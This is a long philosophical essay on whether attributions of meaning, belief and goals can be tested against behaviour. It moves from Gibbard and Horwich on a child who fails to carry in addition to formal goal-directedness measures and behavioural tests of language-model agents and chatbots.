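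### Applying the theory to itself

Gibbard's claim about what "ought" means is itself a claim about meaning, so by his own account it must be normative, and accepting it must be a matter of having a plan. The plan is to accept the sentence "I ought not to kick that dog" if and only if one adopts the plan "Let me not kick that dog", under every supposition that the meanings of the other words allow. Anyone who uses "ought" in this way has accepted his theory. Toppinen adds that she may also need to accept a naturalistic account, perhaps in terms of dispositions to act, of what it is for someone's word to mean OUGHT.

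Critics doubt that expressivism can survive this step. Expressivists usually contrast words like "ought", which express attitudes, with words like "green", which describe things. Boghossian points out that if all claims about meaning are normative, the claim that these words differ also only expresses an attitude, though an expressivist would presumably want it to state a fact. Anandi Hattiangadi makes the stronger charge that the theory undermines itself. Many of the sentences that state it are about meaning, and if such sentences express attitudes that aren't ordinary beliefs, their explanations are only apparent. She also thinks the theory does nothing to explain how thoughts and words come to be about anything.

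Gibbard convinces Toppinen that a theory can be normative all the way through without contradiction. Gibbard accepts that T. M. Scanlon, who thinks there are normative facts that no natural science describes, could agree with nearly everything Gibbard says about the concept of meaning. The remaining difference is that someone who holds Scanlon's view has to explain how creatures shaped by natural selection came to detect such facts. An expressivist like Gibbard doesn't have to, because he doesn't explain normative judgements as detecting anything.

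Hattiangadi's point about aboutness is harder to answer. A plan to accept "Voici un chien" is already about a sentence and a situation, so explaining judgements of meaning through plans assumes that plans can be about things. Gibbard leaves it to a naturalistic theory, perhaps one like Horwich's, to explain how they can. Hill then wonders why we should also keep the normative concept, since choosing "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part" by a norm may give us only a simpler translation. Gibbard replies that people use the concept of meaning for guidance as well as explanation. When a Newtonian asks herself what she means by "mass", she may already know why she has used the word as she has but still need to decide what to accept now.

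## If an attribution says what a system ought to do, can its behaviour count against it?

If Ruth ought to take an umbrella and leaves it at home, she has made a mistake, but it is still true that she ought to have taken it. What people do doesn't refute a claim about what they ought to do. This is awkward for Gibbard and Brandom, who think that attributing a meaning or a belief to someone is partly a claim about what that person ought to do. Someone who answers 115 to Kripke's 68 + 57 may still mean addition by "+" and have got the sum wrong. If a teacher said this about every wrong answer, nothing his pupils wrote could count against his claim that they meant addition.

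### A pupil who doesn't carry

Maya, aged eight, gets every sum right unless she has to carry. For 23 + 45 she writes 68. For 38 + 45 she adds the 8 and the 5, writes down the 3 of 13, does nothing with the 1, and gets 73 instead of 83. Whenever she should carry from the units to the tens, her answer is ten too low.

Her worksheets fit two attributions. She may mean addition by "+" and keep making the same slip. Or she may be following another rule, which for two-digit numbers comes to this:

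*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if the last digits of *x* and *y* add up to less than 10, and *x* + *y* − 10 otherwise.

By this rule, 73 is the right answer. Real pupils do something very similar, even though the formula looks like Kripke's quus. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many wrong answers in school subtraction come from pupils who consistently apply a faulty procedure. Some take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. In his *Reply to Commentators*, Gibbard says that philosophers should discuss elementary steps like carrying rather than whole sums like Kripke's.

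Gibbard's theory allows that someone like Maya can mean addition and still get sums wrong, and he counts this in its favour. But her teacher then needs a way to tell a pupil who gets addition wrong from one who isn't adding.

### Four claims about Maya

A teacher who says that Maya means addition and forgets to carry could have any of four claims in mind:

1. **What she will answer.** She will write 53 for 27 + 36.
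2. **How she will respond to correction.** If she counts out 27 counters and 36 more and gets 63, she will change her answer.
3. **That 53 is a mistake.** She ought to have written 63.
4. **Which dispositions matter.** What she means by "+" depends on the answers she settles on after checking, and not on the ones she gives first.

The claim about her answers is easy to overturn, because she only has to write 63. But it doesn't help the teacher to choose between the attributions, since both predict 53. He can learn more from how she responds to correction:

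| What the teacher does | Likely result if Maya means addition and slips | Likely result if she follows the other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asks her to look again at 38 + 45 | She may notice the missing ten | She leaves 73 as it is |
| Has her count 38 and 45 counters together | She gets 83 and changes her answer | She gets 83 and sees no reason to change her answer |
| Prints a box above the tens column for the carried digit | She makes fewer errors | She doesn't know what the box is for |

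Maya might also change her answer because the teacher frowned. He can check this by frowning at some right answers too. If she gives up 68 as readily as 73, her corrections show only that she wants to please him.

None of these results could contradict the claim that 73 is a mistake. The teacher reaches that claim by combining a result with a view about which dispositions matter:

1. A pupil means addition by "+" if, and only if, she gives way to counting when it disagrees with her written answer.
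2. Maya gives way to counting.
3. So she means addition, and 73 is a mistake.

A colleague who judges pupils by what they write unprompted will reject the first line and accept the second. If Maya had ignored the counters, the teacher would have had to give up either his verdict or his theory, and her behaviour wouldn't have shown him which to give up.

Scientists also need theories to interpret what they observe. An astronomer relies on a theory of how her telescope bends light, but she can test the telescope on a lighthouse whose position she already knows. The teacher can't do the same, because he has no pupil whose meaning he knows independently of any view about which dispositions matter. A more detailed theory doesn't remove the problem. Simon Blackburn suggested that the disposition to add is made up of simpler ones, such as adding single digits and carrying. Maya can add single digits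 but doesn't carry, so someone who accepts this still has to decide whether she has enough of these simpler dispositions.

The teacher can still give reasons for his theory. According to Gibbard, people assess theories of meaning much as they assess moral standards, by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. If a theory implied that children who forget to carry never mean addition, most teachers would count that against the theory.

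### What a plan adds to the evidence

Hill notes that, for Gibbard, meaning supervenes on natural facts, so two pupils can't differ in what they mean by "+" unless they also differ in some natural respect, such as their dispositions, their history or how the people around them use the sign. Evidence about Maya therefore bears on the teacher's verdict that she means addition, because a pupil with different dispositions might deserve a different verdict.

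The relevant facts may include more than Maya's own behaviour. If everyone else in her school also ignores the carried digit, a teacher who goes by what the community does, like Gibbard's Tyler, will say she follows the other rule.

Supervenience doesn't determine which verdict is right, because it is consistent with both "Every pupil like Maya means addition" and "Every pupil like Maya follows the other rule". On Gibbard's account, the teacher chooses between them by planning what to write if he were Maya, with her habits and training. He learns from the evidence what being Maya involves, but he still has to make the plan. Gibbard's own example of such a plan, which he doesn't insist on, is to balance simplicity against closeness of fit to what the speaker is disposed to say. These conflict in Maya's case, since addition is arguably the simpler rule but the other one fits her answers exactly.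 The teacher could use more worksheets to find out how often she fails to carry, but he would still have to decide how many failures are too many for her to count as meaning addition.

Gibbard holds that people who disagree about Maya after seeing all the evidence are still disagreeing about something. In the case of the Newtonian Pierre, he calls what is in dispute a "quasi-fact" about which sentences Pierre ideally ought to accept. We can assert or deny a quasi-fact and give reasons, as we do with ordinary facts.

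He later applied his distinction between the property of meaning and the concept of meaning to the word "fact". The fact that Maya means addition is natural if facts are states of affairs, and normative if facts are true thoughts.

Maya may not know everything that bears on what she ought to write. Gibbard points out that a person can learn a lot about her own linguistic habits by imagining cases and seeing what she would say, but perhaps not everything. Maya may sincerely believe that she always carries when her worksheets show that she doesn't.

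The teacher can let evidence count against his verdict by choosing his plan before he sees the results, as examiners agree on a marking scheme before they read the scripts. Suppose he says in advance that he will stop crediting Maya with addition if she ignores the counters. If she does ignore them, he has to withdraw the attribution or change the plan. He can change the plan whatever she does, but supervenience makes the change harder to accept, because the new plan has to apply to every pupil with the same dispositions in the same surroundings. He may then have to credit addition to children he had always said didn't understand it.

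### Watching the scorekeepers

On Brandom's theory, an observer in Maya's classroom has plenty to record. The teacher puts a cross beside 73 and makes her do the sum again, and her classmates stop copying her answers. Claims about these attitudes and sanctions are ordinary empirical claims. An observer who thinks the class treats carrying as compulsory will have to reconsider if nobody ever objects to 73.

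The observer can't tell from these attitudes whether the scores are correct. Suppose every teacher in a school marks 73 as the right answer to 38 + 45 and 83 as wrong. On Brandom's account, their agreement doesn't make 73 the sum. But the observer may discover that the same teachers buy 38 pencils and then 45 more, expect to find 73 in the cupboard, and are puzzled when they count 83. They are then committed both to there being 73 pencils and to there being 83, which are incompatible by the teachers' own scorekeeping.

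The observer then has evidence that the teachers need to give something up, but the evidence doesn't show what. They could correct their arithmetic, or they could decide that "+" was never meant to predict how many pencils are in the cupboard. She has to keep score herself to say which they ought to do, and another observer with the same notes might keep score differently.

### Horwich's naturalistic alternative

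In *Obligations of Meaning*, Horwich argues that "meaning" is a purely naturalistic word, like "electron". According to a review of his book *Reflections on Meaning*, his theory gives an account of use in terms of dispositions to accept sentences, or their counterparts in a language of thought. Roughly, on this theory, what a person means by a word is the basic tendency that, with other factors, explains everything she does with it.

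On this theory, a teacher who asks what Maya means by "+" is asking which tendency explains her answers. Maya might tend to treat a sum as the result of counting two groups together, but lose the carried digit because she can't hold it in mind while she adds the tens. Or she may have learned to treat each column as a separate sum. The memory explanation is favoured if the box above the tens column helps her at once, or if she makes more errors when she is tired or in a hurry.

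Horwich sees a possible difficulty here. A disposition shows itself only when nothing interferes with it, so theorists could explain the same behaviour by combining different dispositions with different lists of what interferes. One could say that Maya is disposed to add but her poor memory interferes, while another says that she is disposed to follow the other rule and nothing interferes. In the same chapter, Horwich argues that it is hard to find rival explanations that fit the evidence equally well, because we have so much evidence about how people think and their thoughts are so closely connected. This is plausible for Maya, because psychologists could test her memory with tasks that don't involve sums.

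Horwich also tries to account for mistakes without basing meaning on an "ought". He draws on Wittgenstein, who asked how someone watching a game could tell the players' mistakes from correct play, and answered that players behave in characteristic ways when they make a mistake. People do this too when they correct a slip of the tongue, and an observer could recognise it without knowing their language. Horwich therefore suggests that a person follows a rule if she tends to conform to it and feels dissatisfied, or corrects herself, when she doesn't.

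If Maya winces and crosses out 73, we can see that she treats it as a mistake. This doesn't show that it *is* one, since she might also reach 83 by luck, wince, and change it to 73. Horwich claims only that someone with these reactions has a practical reason to keep to her own rule.

*Horwich on Meaning and Use* argues that no account of meaning in terms of dispositions can satisfy common sense, which treats meanings as entities of some kind. It concludes that it is too early to demand this of theories of meaning, and doesn't reject dispositional accounts. Horwich answers by identifying the meaning with the disposition itself.

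### The chess board

Hill gives a reason to think that meanings affect what people do. A friend tells him, "I'll meet you at Irv's at 3. Bring your chess board." Hill arrives at Irv's Restaurant at three with a chess board because of what the sentences meant and because he understood them. If meanings help explain behaviour in this way, behaviour can be evidence about meanings. If Hill had come at five with a pack of cards, his friend would have had some reason to think he had misunderstood.

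Hill admits that Gibbard can partly accommodate this. The natural facts on which meanings supervene have effects, so meanings do too. But on Gibbard's view they have effects only because of those facts, and not *as* meanings. A naturalist can say more simply that meanings are causes, and Hill thinks Gibbard's more complicated view carries a heavier burden of proof.

Gibbard replies that such explanations are like the claim that a revolution broke out because the regime was bad. "Maya wrote 68 for 23 + 45 because she means addition" can be short for a very long list of alternatives. Either meaning addition consists in having some natural property P, and having P led her to write 68, or it consists in having Q, and having Q led her to write it, and so on.

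Psychologists could test whether a particular property led Maya to write 68, but no test on her could show that to mean addition is to have that property. Gibbard grants that the analysis is contorted, but accepts this for the sake of the concept's role in guiding people.

Gibbard also uses Horwich's theory to argue for his own. Suppose a mental prototype with unequal sides best explains how someone uses "rectangle". Gibbard thinks people asked to plan for being this speaker might still count squares as rectangles, because that makes the system simpler. He expects they would also take her word to include squares. If so, the connection between "meaning" and what to accept explains how we use the word "meaning", and by Horwich's standard that connection is what the word means.

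Maya could be a similar case. If her basic tendency is to treat each column separately, Horwich's theory seems to imply that she doesn't mean addition. Many teachers would probably say that she does mean addition and needs to learn to carry. A survey could test whether they would, which would provide evidence about what teachers mean by "meaning", but it would not settle which of the two concepts they should use.

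### When an attribution changes the pupil

Teachers usually tell pupils what they think of their work. Maya's teacher says, "You know how to add, you just forgot to carry." After a month of this, she carries. Her answers now fit the claim that she means addition, but his correction helped to bring this about. If he had praised her answer of 73, she might have settled into a rule without carrying.

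The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think that attributions shape people in this way all the time. McGeer argues that when children learn to talk about beliefs and desires, they also learn to behave in ways others can make sense of, and that people keep holding themselves and one another to these expectations. Zawidzki calls the wider process "mindshaping", and in his 2013 book *Mindshaping* he argues that it is more basic than mindreading. Any behaviour fits far too many combinations of beliefs and desires for an observer to sort through in time. On his view, we predict one another as well as we do because imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms have already made us alike.

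In a 1975 study, Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen found an effect of this kind in American schools. Some seven- and eight-year-olds repeatedly heard that they were good at mathematics or worked hard at it, while others heard that they *should* be good at it or work harder. The children who heard that they already had the ability or the motivation improved more, although simple rewards for solving problems also worked well.

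Attributions have limited influence. In 2005 Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of research on teachers' expectations and concluded that these are sometimes self-fulfilling, but the effects are usually small. They thought teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results mainly because the expectations are accurate.

Even small effects matter to someone who wants to know what Maya meant by "+" in September, before her teacher had said anything. Her later answers show what she means now, and her responses to correction are not entirely reliable evidence of what she meant then. When she counts the counters and changes 73 to 83, she may have meant addition all along, or she may be learning only then what "+" is for. An observer should therefore collect as many answers as possible before anyone corrects her, without revealing his own opinion.

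The attribution can be true even though it is partly self-fulfilling. By June Maya is adding, and anyone can check this by giving her new sums. Brandom would treat the teacher's influence as part of making the attribution, because attributing a commitment to Maya partly means being ready to hold her to it.

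## Can the fit between an attribution and behaviour be measured?

Maya's teacher has to decide how many carries a pupil can miss and still mean addition. Philosophers mostly leave such thresholds vague. Some economists and computer scientists have tried to be exact by defining a class of possible attributions and calculating how well the best of them fits what a system does. The choice of class matters as much as the calculation, because some classes are so broad that they contain a perfect fit for almost any behaviour.

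### Two shopping trips

Ruth buys fruit on two days, when the prices of apples and pears are different:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Cost of 1 apple and 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples and 1 pear | Ruth buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | $5 | $4 | 1 apple and 2 pears |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | $4 | $5 | 2 apples and 1 pear |

Suppose she always prefers more fruit to less. On Monday her $5 would have bought three apples and a pear, which she would prefer to two apples and a pear. She bought one apple and two pears instead, so she must like one apple and two pears more than two apples and a pear. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase shows that she likes one apple and two pears less than two apples and a pear, so no stable preference fits both days.

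In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that only contradictions of this kind prevent a buyer's purchases from fitting a utility function, which gives each basket a number for how much the buyer wants it. A basket is "revealed preferred" to another if the buyer chose it when the other cost no more, and "strictly revealed preferred" if the other cost less. Purchases satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if they contain no loop in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. As *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) states the theorem, a finite set of purchases fits a continuous utility function on which more is always better if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP.

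Afriat also turned this yes-or-no test into a score, the critical cost efficiency index. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) explains that a score of 0.95 means some utility function ranks each chosen basket above every basket that was more than 5% cheaper. Ruth scores 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if we compare her $5 baskets only with baskets that cost less than $4. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes another score, the money pump index, which measures how much a trader could make from Ruth's inconsistency. He could buy each basket on the day it costs $4 and sell it to her for $5 on the other day, making $2 from every $10 she spends.

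Even a low score doesn't show that Ruth has no stable preference of any kind. On both days she bought more of the more expensive fruit, so she may like expensive fruit. Afriat's test can't detect that preference because it covers only preferences about amounts of fruit. It also assumes that her tastes didn't change overnight.

A perfect score can also mean very little. Afriat's requirement that more is better rules out a utility function that gives every basket the same number, which any purchases would fit. But if prices never change, nobody can violate GARP, so even a buyer who picks fruit at random will pass. Researchers therefore need to know how easily random choices would have passed, and *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) mentions a statistical test for this. Passing also doesn't show which preferences the buyer has. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that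 many different utility functions may fit the same purchases.

### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

Afriat's test assumes that Ruth knows the prices. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test for beliefs and goals together. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, an agent must choose actions without seeing the state of the world, and its rewards depend on both the state and the action. Biehl and Virgo assume that the observer knows the system's internal states, the output it gives in each state, and how each input changes its state.

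The observer then imagines a world with hidden states and rewards, and translates every internal state into a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the hidden states. The attribution has to meet two conditions:

1. When an input moves the system to a new internal state, the new belief is the one that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives for the old belief and that input.
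2. Every output is the best action, given the belief and the rewards.

In their worked example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden world is in the first of two states. Call the states A and B. At 0, the machine is certain that the world is in B. It gives an output that, in the imagined world, makes A and B equally likely at the next step. It then receives an input that has probability 1/5 if the world is in A and 3/5 if it is in B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A should now be:

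(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 1/4

The machine does move from 0 to 0.25. If it moved to 0.3, the attribution would fail.

This test is very strict. Biehl and Virgo admit that it excludes any system that updates its beliefs only approximately, which surely includes Ruth. But the imagined world doesn't have to resemble the real one, because the test requires beliefs to be consistent rather than correct.

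That freedom allows trivial attributions. For any machine with no randomness, an observer can posit a hidden world whose state changes with each input exactly as the machine's does. The observer can then say that the machine always knows the state of this world and is rewarded for doing whatever it in fact does in that state. This attribution meets both conditions however the machine behaves. A successful translation is therefore informative only if the observer has some reason to prefer it to the trivial one.

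### Ku's decision algorithm for a brain

June Ku has proposed a way to choose between such translations for a human brain, as part of a plan for giving an AI system goals based on what people value. Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* starts from a complete causal model of a brain and looks for the "decision algorithm" that the brain carries out, described in terms of degrees of belief and preferences. As in Biehl and Virgo's test, letting the brain run for a moment and then translating its state must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm.

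Many algorithms could pass, so Ku adds requirements, listed in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. The algorithm should greatly compress the description of how the brain's states change. Its probabilities should be coherent, its choices should serve its preferences, and it should explain as much as possible. Compression resembles Dennett's standard for a real pattern, and the demands for coherence and rational choice are a form of charity.

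An attribution would score worse if it fit the brain's activity only with a long list of exceptions, or if the best translation gave someone incoherent probabilities. Charity counts against the interpretation on which Ruth wants to get wet and always acts against her desires, but not against the one on which she wants to do whatever she does, because she is then perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann found that descriptions of this second kind are also about as short as any. Ku would have to exclude this interpretation of Ruth by showing that it matches the brain's causal steps less well, or explains fewer of them. As with Lewis's principles, someone who weighted compression above charity could end up with a different algorithm.

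Nobody can run this procedure to find out what a particular person believes. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the brains in it, and no one has such a model of even one human brain. The measure of compression, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, is also uncomputable, so no program can calculate it in every case. Ku replies that it could be approximated and that the rest is computable in principle, though its complexity may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". Ku has written the proposal as computer code, which makes its assumptions unusually explicit.

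### A goal for every deterministic system

Biehl and Virgo's test and Ku's both require an observer to look inside the system. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask what an observer could conclude from behaviour alone. They assume the observer already knows how likely each output is after any sequence of inputs and outputs.

They represent these dispositions by what they call a transducer. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), defines it as a set of probabilities for the system's next output, paired with a rule that takes an input and a possible output and returns a new transducer. The new transducer describes what the system would do from then on.

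An attribution is a second transducer, called a teleo-environment, which takes the system's actions as input and outputs what the system's sensors receive. At each step, it also signals success or failure, but the system never receives this signal. The teleo-environment represents both the world as the system believes it to be and what the system wants. The attribution is permissible if no other pattern of behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in that world.

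Oddly, this definition lets an observer attribute a belief that the system's own evidence makes unlikely. Suppose that Ruth needs to succeed only once, and there is a 90% chance that she already has. If she has, action A would bring another success, but otherwise only action B will work. She can't tell whether she has succeeded, so she should choose B, since her choice matters only if she hasn't. McGregor and his co-authors prove that an observer can always update the attributed beliefs by assuming, at every step, that success has not yet happened. They call this "value-laden filtering". An observer who used it would describe Ruth as certain that she hasn't succeeded, despite the 90% chance that she has. Her choice fits that description just as well as one on which she knows the odds and doesn't care about a second success.

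A goal fully specifies a system's behaviour if anything else the system might do would be worse. Their main result is that the systems with such a goal are exactly the deterministic ones, which never act at random. A system that acts at random has no such goal, because it is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic systems and can't do better than the best of them. For any deterministic system, one can imagine a world in which any departure from what it actually does makes success impossible. If the system believes it lives in such a world and wants to succeed, it will act exactly as it actually does.

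McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it means that goal-directed behaviour has no distinguishing feature. Behaviour can refute a particular attribution, but not the claim that a system has some goal in some imagined world. Even a system that acts at random is trivially optimal in a world where its actions don't affect its success.

The authors suspect that better attributions will come from considering a system's limitations. For example, a driver has to take the second of two identical turnings but can't remember whether she has passed the first. She will take the first if she always turns, and miss the second if she never does. Her best policy is to turn with probability 1/2 at each turning, which succeeds a quarter of the time. Random behaviour can therefore be the single best policy for a system without memory. Their framework doesn't yet determine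 which of the many permissible attributions an observer should prefer.

An earlier approach by Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) compares the hypothesis that a system is an agent with a goal to the hypothesis that it is "just a device". It assigns simpler goals a higher prior probability. This should keep the trivial goal from being judged the more probable explanation, because describing that goal takes at least as much information as describing the system as a device. The companion paper questions whether agents and other systems form two classes that could be distinguished by their behaviour.

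### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a graded score based on Dennett's intentional stance. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a short corridor with cheese at one end, which it can detect, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To score the hypothesis that it wants cheese, an observer proceeds as follows:

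1. Give getting the cheese a utility of 1 and missing it −1.
2. For each level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that reaches it. This avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. Here it goes towards the cheese with probability *e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β), where β measures how reliably it pursues the goal.
3. Choose the β that best predicts the mouse. For 80%, β is ln 2, or about 0.69.
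4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to what the mouse does, and subtract the same average for a guess of 50%.

The score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. The same formula gives scores for other mice:

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
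| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it, because β can be negative. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, so we can't use it to decide whether Ruth wants to stay dry, or wants to get wet and is anti-rational. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. This would separate the two attributions, but only by assuming that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want.

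When the observer doesn't know the goal, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. The class has to exclude functions of the system's own actions, or every deterministic system would get the maximum score for the goal of doing what it does. According to the paper, scoring a language model on the text it produces therefore wouldn't be very informative. The paper instead defines utility over the results of actions, such as where the mouse ends up. A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect.

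The researchers tested the measure on a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row, and a wind sometimes blows it upwards. They calculated the best policy and then replaced between 10% and 90% of its moves with random ones. As the share of random moves rose, the score fell towards zero, whether it was measured against the actual reward or the best goal a neural network could find.

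In a second experiment, the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge. The score for the actual reward fell, because doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of trying, but the score for the best goal the network could find stayed high. The agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so the measure scored the narrower goal of reaching only those squares above the reward the researchers had used to design the policy. If the policy's goal is the one its designers gave it, the best-fitting attribution was wrong.

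The paper also proves that if a system's actions affect an outcome only through an earlier state of the world, the system scores at least as high for goals about that state as for goals about the outcome. A mouse, for example, will seem at least as intent on reaching certain positions as on getting cheese. To find out whether it cares about the cheese itself, an observer has to break the connection between position and cheese, for instance by moving the cheese after the mouse has learned where it is.

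Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of the fit between an attribution and behaviour can be objective. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would settle for cream cheese. They also imagine two mice competing for the cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and modelling what each mouse thinks about the other soon becomes too complex to compute.

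The difficulty with two mice is a serious practical limit, since most human behaviour involves other people. The questions about cheese are less damaging, because an experimenter can offer cream cheese, or feed the mouse first, and see what it does. Observers choose the variables and the class of goals, but two observers who agree on these and on the environment will calculate the same score for how well the mouse's behaviour fits.

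### A language model and a useless key

MacDermott and colleagues scored policies that they had calculated themselves. Trained systems raise a further problem for such measures, because a system that fails to reach a goal may not be pursuing it or may lack the ability to reach it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, describe a measure by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) that tries to separate the two. It estimates what a model can do on the relevant subtasks, and then how fully the model uses those abilities on the whole task. Everitt's group found that this measure differs from plain task performance in language models.

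Arghal's group tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, by asking it to move one square at a time to a goal on a grid it could see in full. The share of its moves that were optimal fell as the grids grew larger and had more walls. It didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. This suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to an accidental feature of the layout.

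A high share of optimal moves should be compared with what chance would produce, as should a result from Afriat's test. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, and in those positions an agent moving at random would be right about half the time. MEG corrects for this by subtracting the success of a random guess.

Arghal's group then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, so that the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. On another grid, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal 71% of the time on that grid, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key.

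If we assume only that the model wants to reach the goal square, its moves towards the useless key are errors and lower the fit. The hypothesis that it also wants keys would predict many of those moves. So would the hypothesis that it wants only the goal but wrongly expects to need a key, just as it needed one on the grids with a door. To tell these two hypotheses apart, an experimenter could clearly tell the model that there is no door and see whether it still goes for the key.

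## What have behavioural tests of language models shown?

In the key experiment, a language model had to find its way across a grid. In most others, the model only answers questions, and its answers are harder to use as evidence of belief than Ruth's. When Ruth says it will pour and takes an umbrella, her words and her action support each other. A chatbot may produce "I think it will rain" just because people have written many similar sentences.

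A language model is a network that takes text and computes how likely each possible next word is. A program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the network to predict a vast amount of human writing, then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. That writing may include well-known psychological tests with their solutions, so a right answer may be memorised. The program usually picks words partly at random, so testers often have to ask the same question many times to estimate how likely each answer is.

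### One network, many conversations

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that Saturday's match is off, and it suggests other plans for her afternoon. At the same moment, Ivan tells the chatbot the match is on, and it advises him when to leave. If a single believer is having both conversations, it seems to contradict itself, but there is no contradiction if each conversation has its own believer.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers asks which of several things a user is talking to. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists his candidates as the model, a hardware instance, a virtual instance and a thread. The model is the trained network, which any number of computers can run. A hardware instance is the network running on particular machines. Those machines may process two users' messages together, and either user's next message may go to other machines.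 A virtual instance is a running copy considered as software, and a thread is a series of exchanges linked by a record of the conversation. Chalmers's paper favours virtual entities tied to such threads.

This fits the two conversations about the match, because what Ruth said affects only the replies to her. But the model will answer "Paris" in both if asked for the capital of France, because both rely on what the network learned in training. An observer can explain that answer without distinguishing between the conversations.

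Ruth can also ask the chatbot to answer as Sherlock Holmes. It will then say that it lives in Baker Street, and we would naturally attribute this belief to the character. She can check this by asking the chatbot to drop the role. But the polite assistant who then replies may be another character that the network learned to play in training, and no instruction is certain to produce an answer that doesn't come from a character.

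### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that it will rain if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it will rain. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. He uses the interpretivist's test for belief but does not claim that passing it amounts to believing. Dennett would say that a system with rich enough quasi-beliefs simply has beliefs. A representationalist would also ask about its inner states, and others would ask whether it is conscious. They can all agree about a chatbot's quasi-beliefs while disagreeing about whether it has real beliefs.

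Replacing "desires" with "quasi-desires" doesn't make a chatbot any easier to interpret. If two opposite sets of desires fit everything it would say, so do two opposite sets of quasi-desires, and an observer still needs a reason to prefer one.

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* objects that the test is too easy to pass. ELIZA, a 1960s program, turned users' remarks into questions, so we could say that it quasi-desired to know more about them. The essay holds that the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree, and that philosophers must eventually decide whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Bennett's stricter condition for attributing beliefs answers part of the objection. A short list of word-matching rules explains everything ELIZA printed, so attributing a desire to it adds nothing to the explanation, but no such list explains a language model's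 answers. Philosophers would still have to decide whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs, though Chalmers only meant to postpone that decision.

### What does a chatbot want?

In *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) start from the idea that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on what people have written and create no content of their own. They answer the objection that models produce new sentences by arguing that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from human-written text. They find it harder to explain how a model could use a new name for a new thing. For example, Ruth might describe a stray cat to a chatbot, which from then on calls it "Admiral Biscuit", a name no earlier writer used for that cat.

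If the chatbot intends to refer to the cat, its use of the name is easy to explain. Interpretationists can say it has this intention if that best explains its overall behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. But a defender of the photocopier comparison can reply that Ruth, who understood the name, could have fixed its reference by accepting it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, start from a similar premise but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, and that it can't plausibly have them. They also reject the suggestion that a model could defer to human speakers, the way people who can't recognise an elm rely on experts for the meaning of "elm". An interpretationist can agree that literal meaning requires these intentions and still hold that a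 model could plausibly have them.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have used interpretationism to ask what ChatGPT wants. A chatbot normally replies politely to a rude message copied from an internet forum. This fits a desire to be helpful better than a desire to predict the next word of human text, which was ChatGPT's first training task. If it wanted to predict the next word, it should reply rudely, because that is how such exchanges usually continue.

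Someone could save the first answer by saying that the model wants to predict what a helpful assistant would write. This fits every polite reply, but only because its predictions come from the other account. Similarly, Dennett learned nothing new by attributing to a lectern a desire to stay put.

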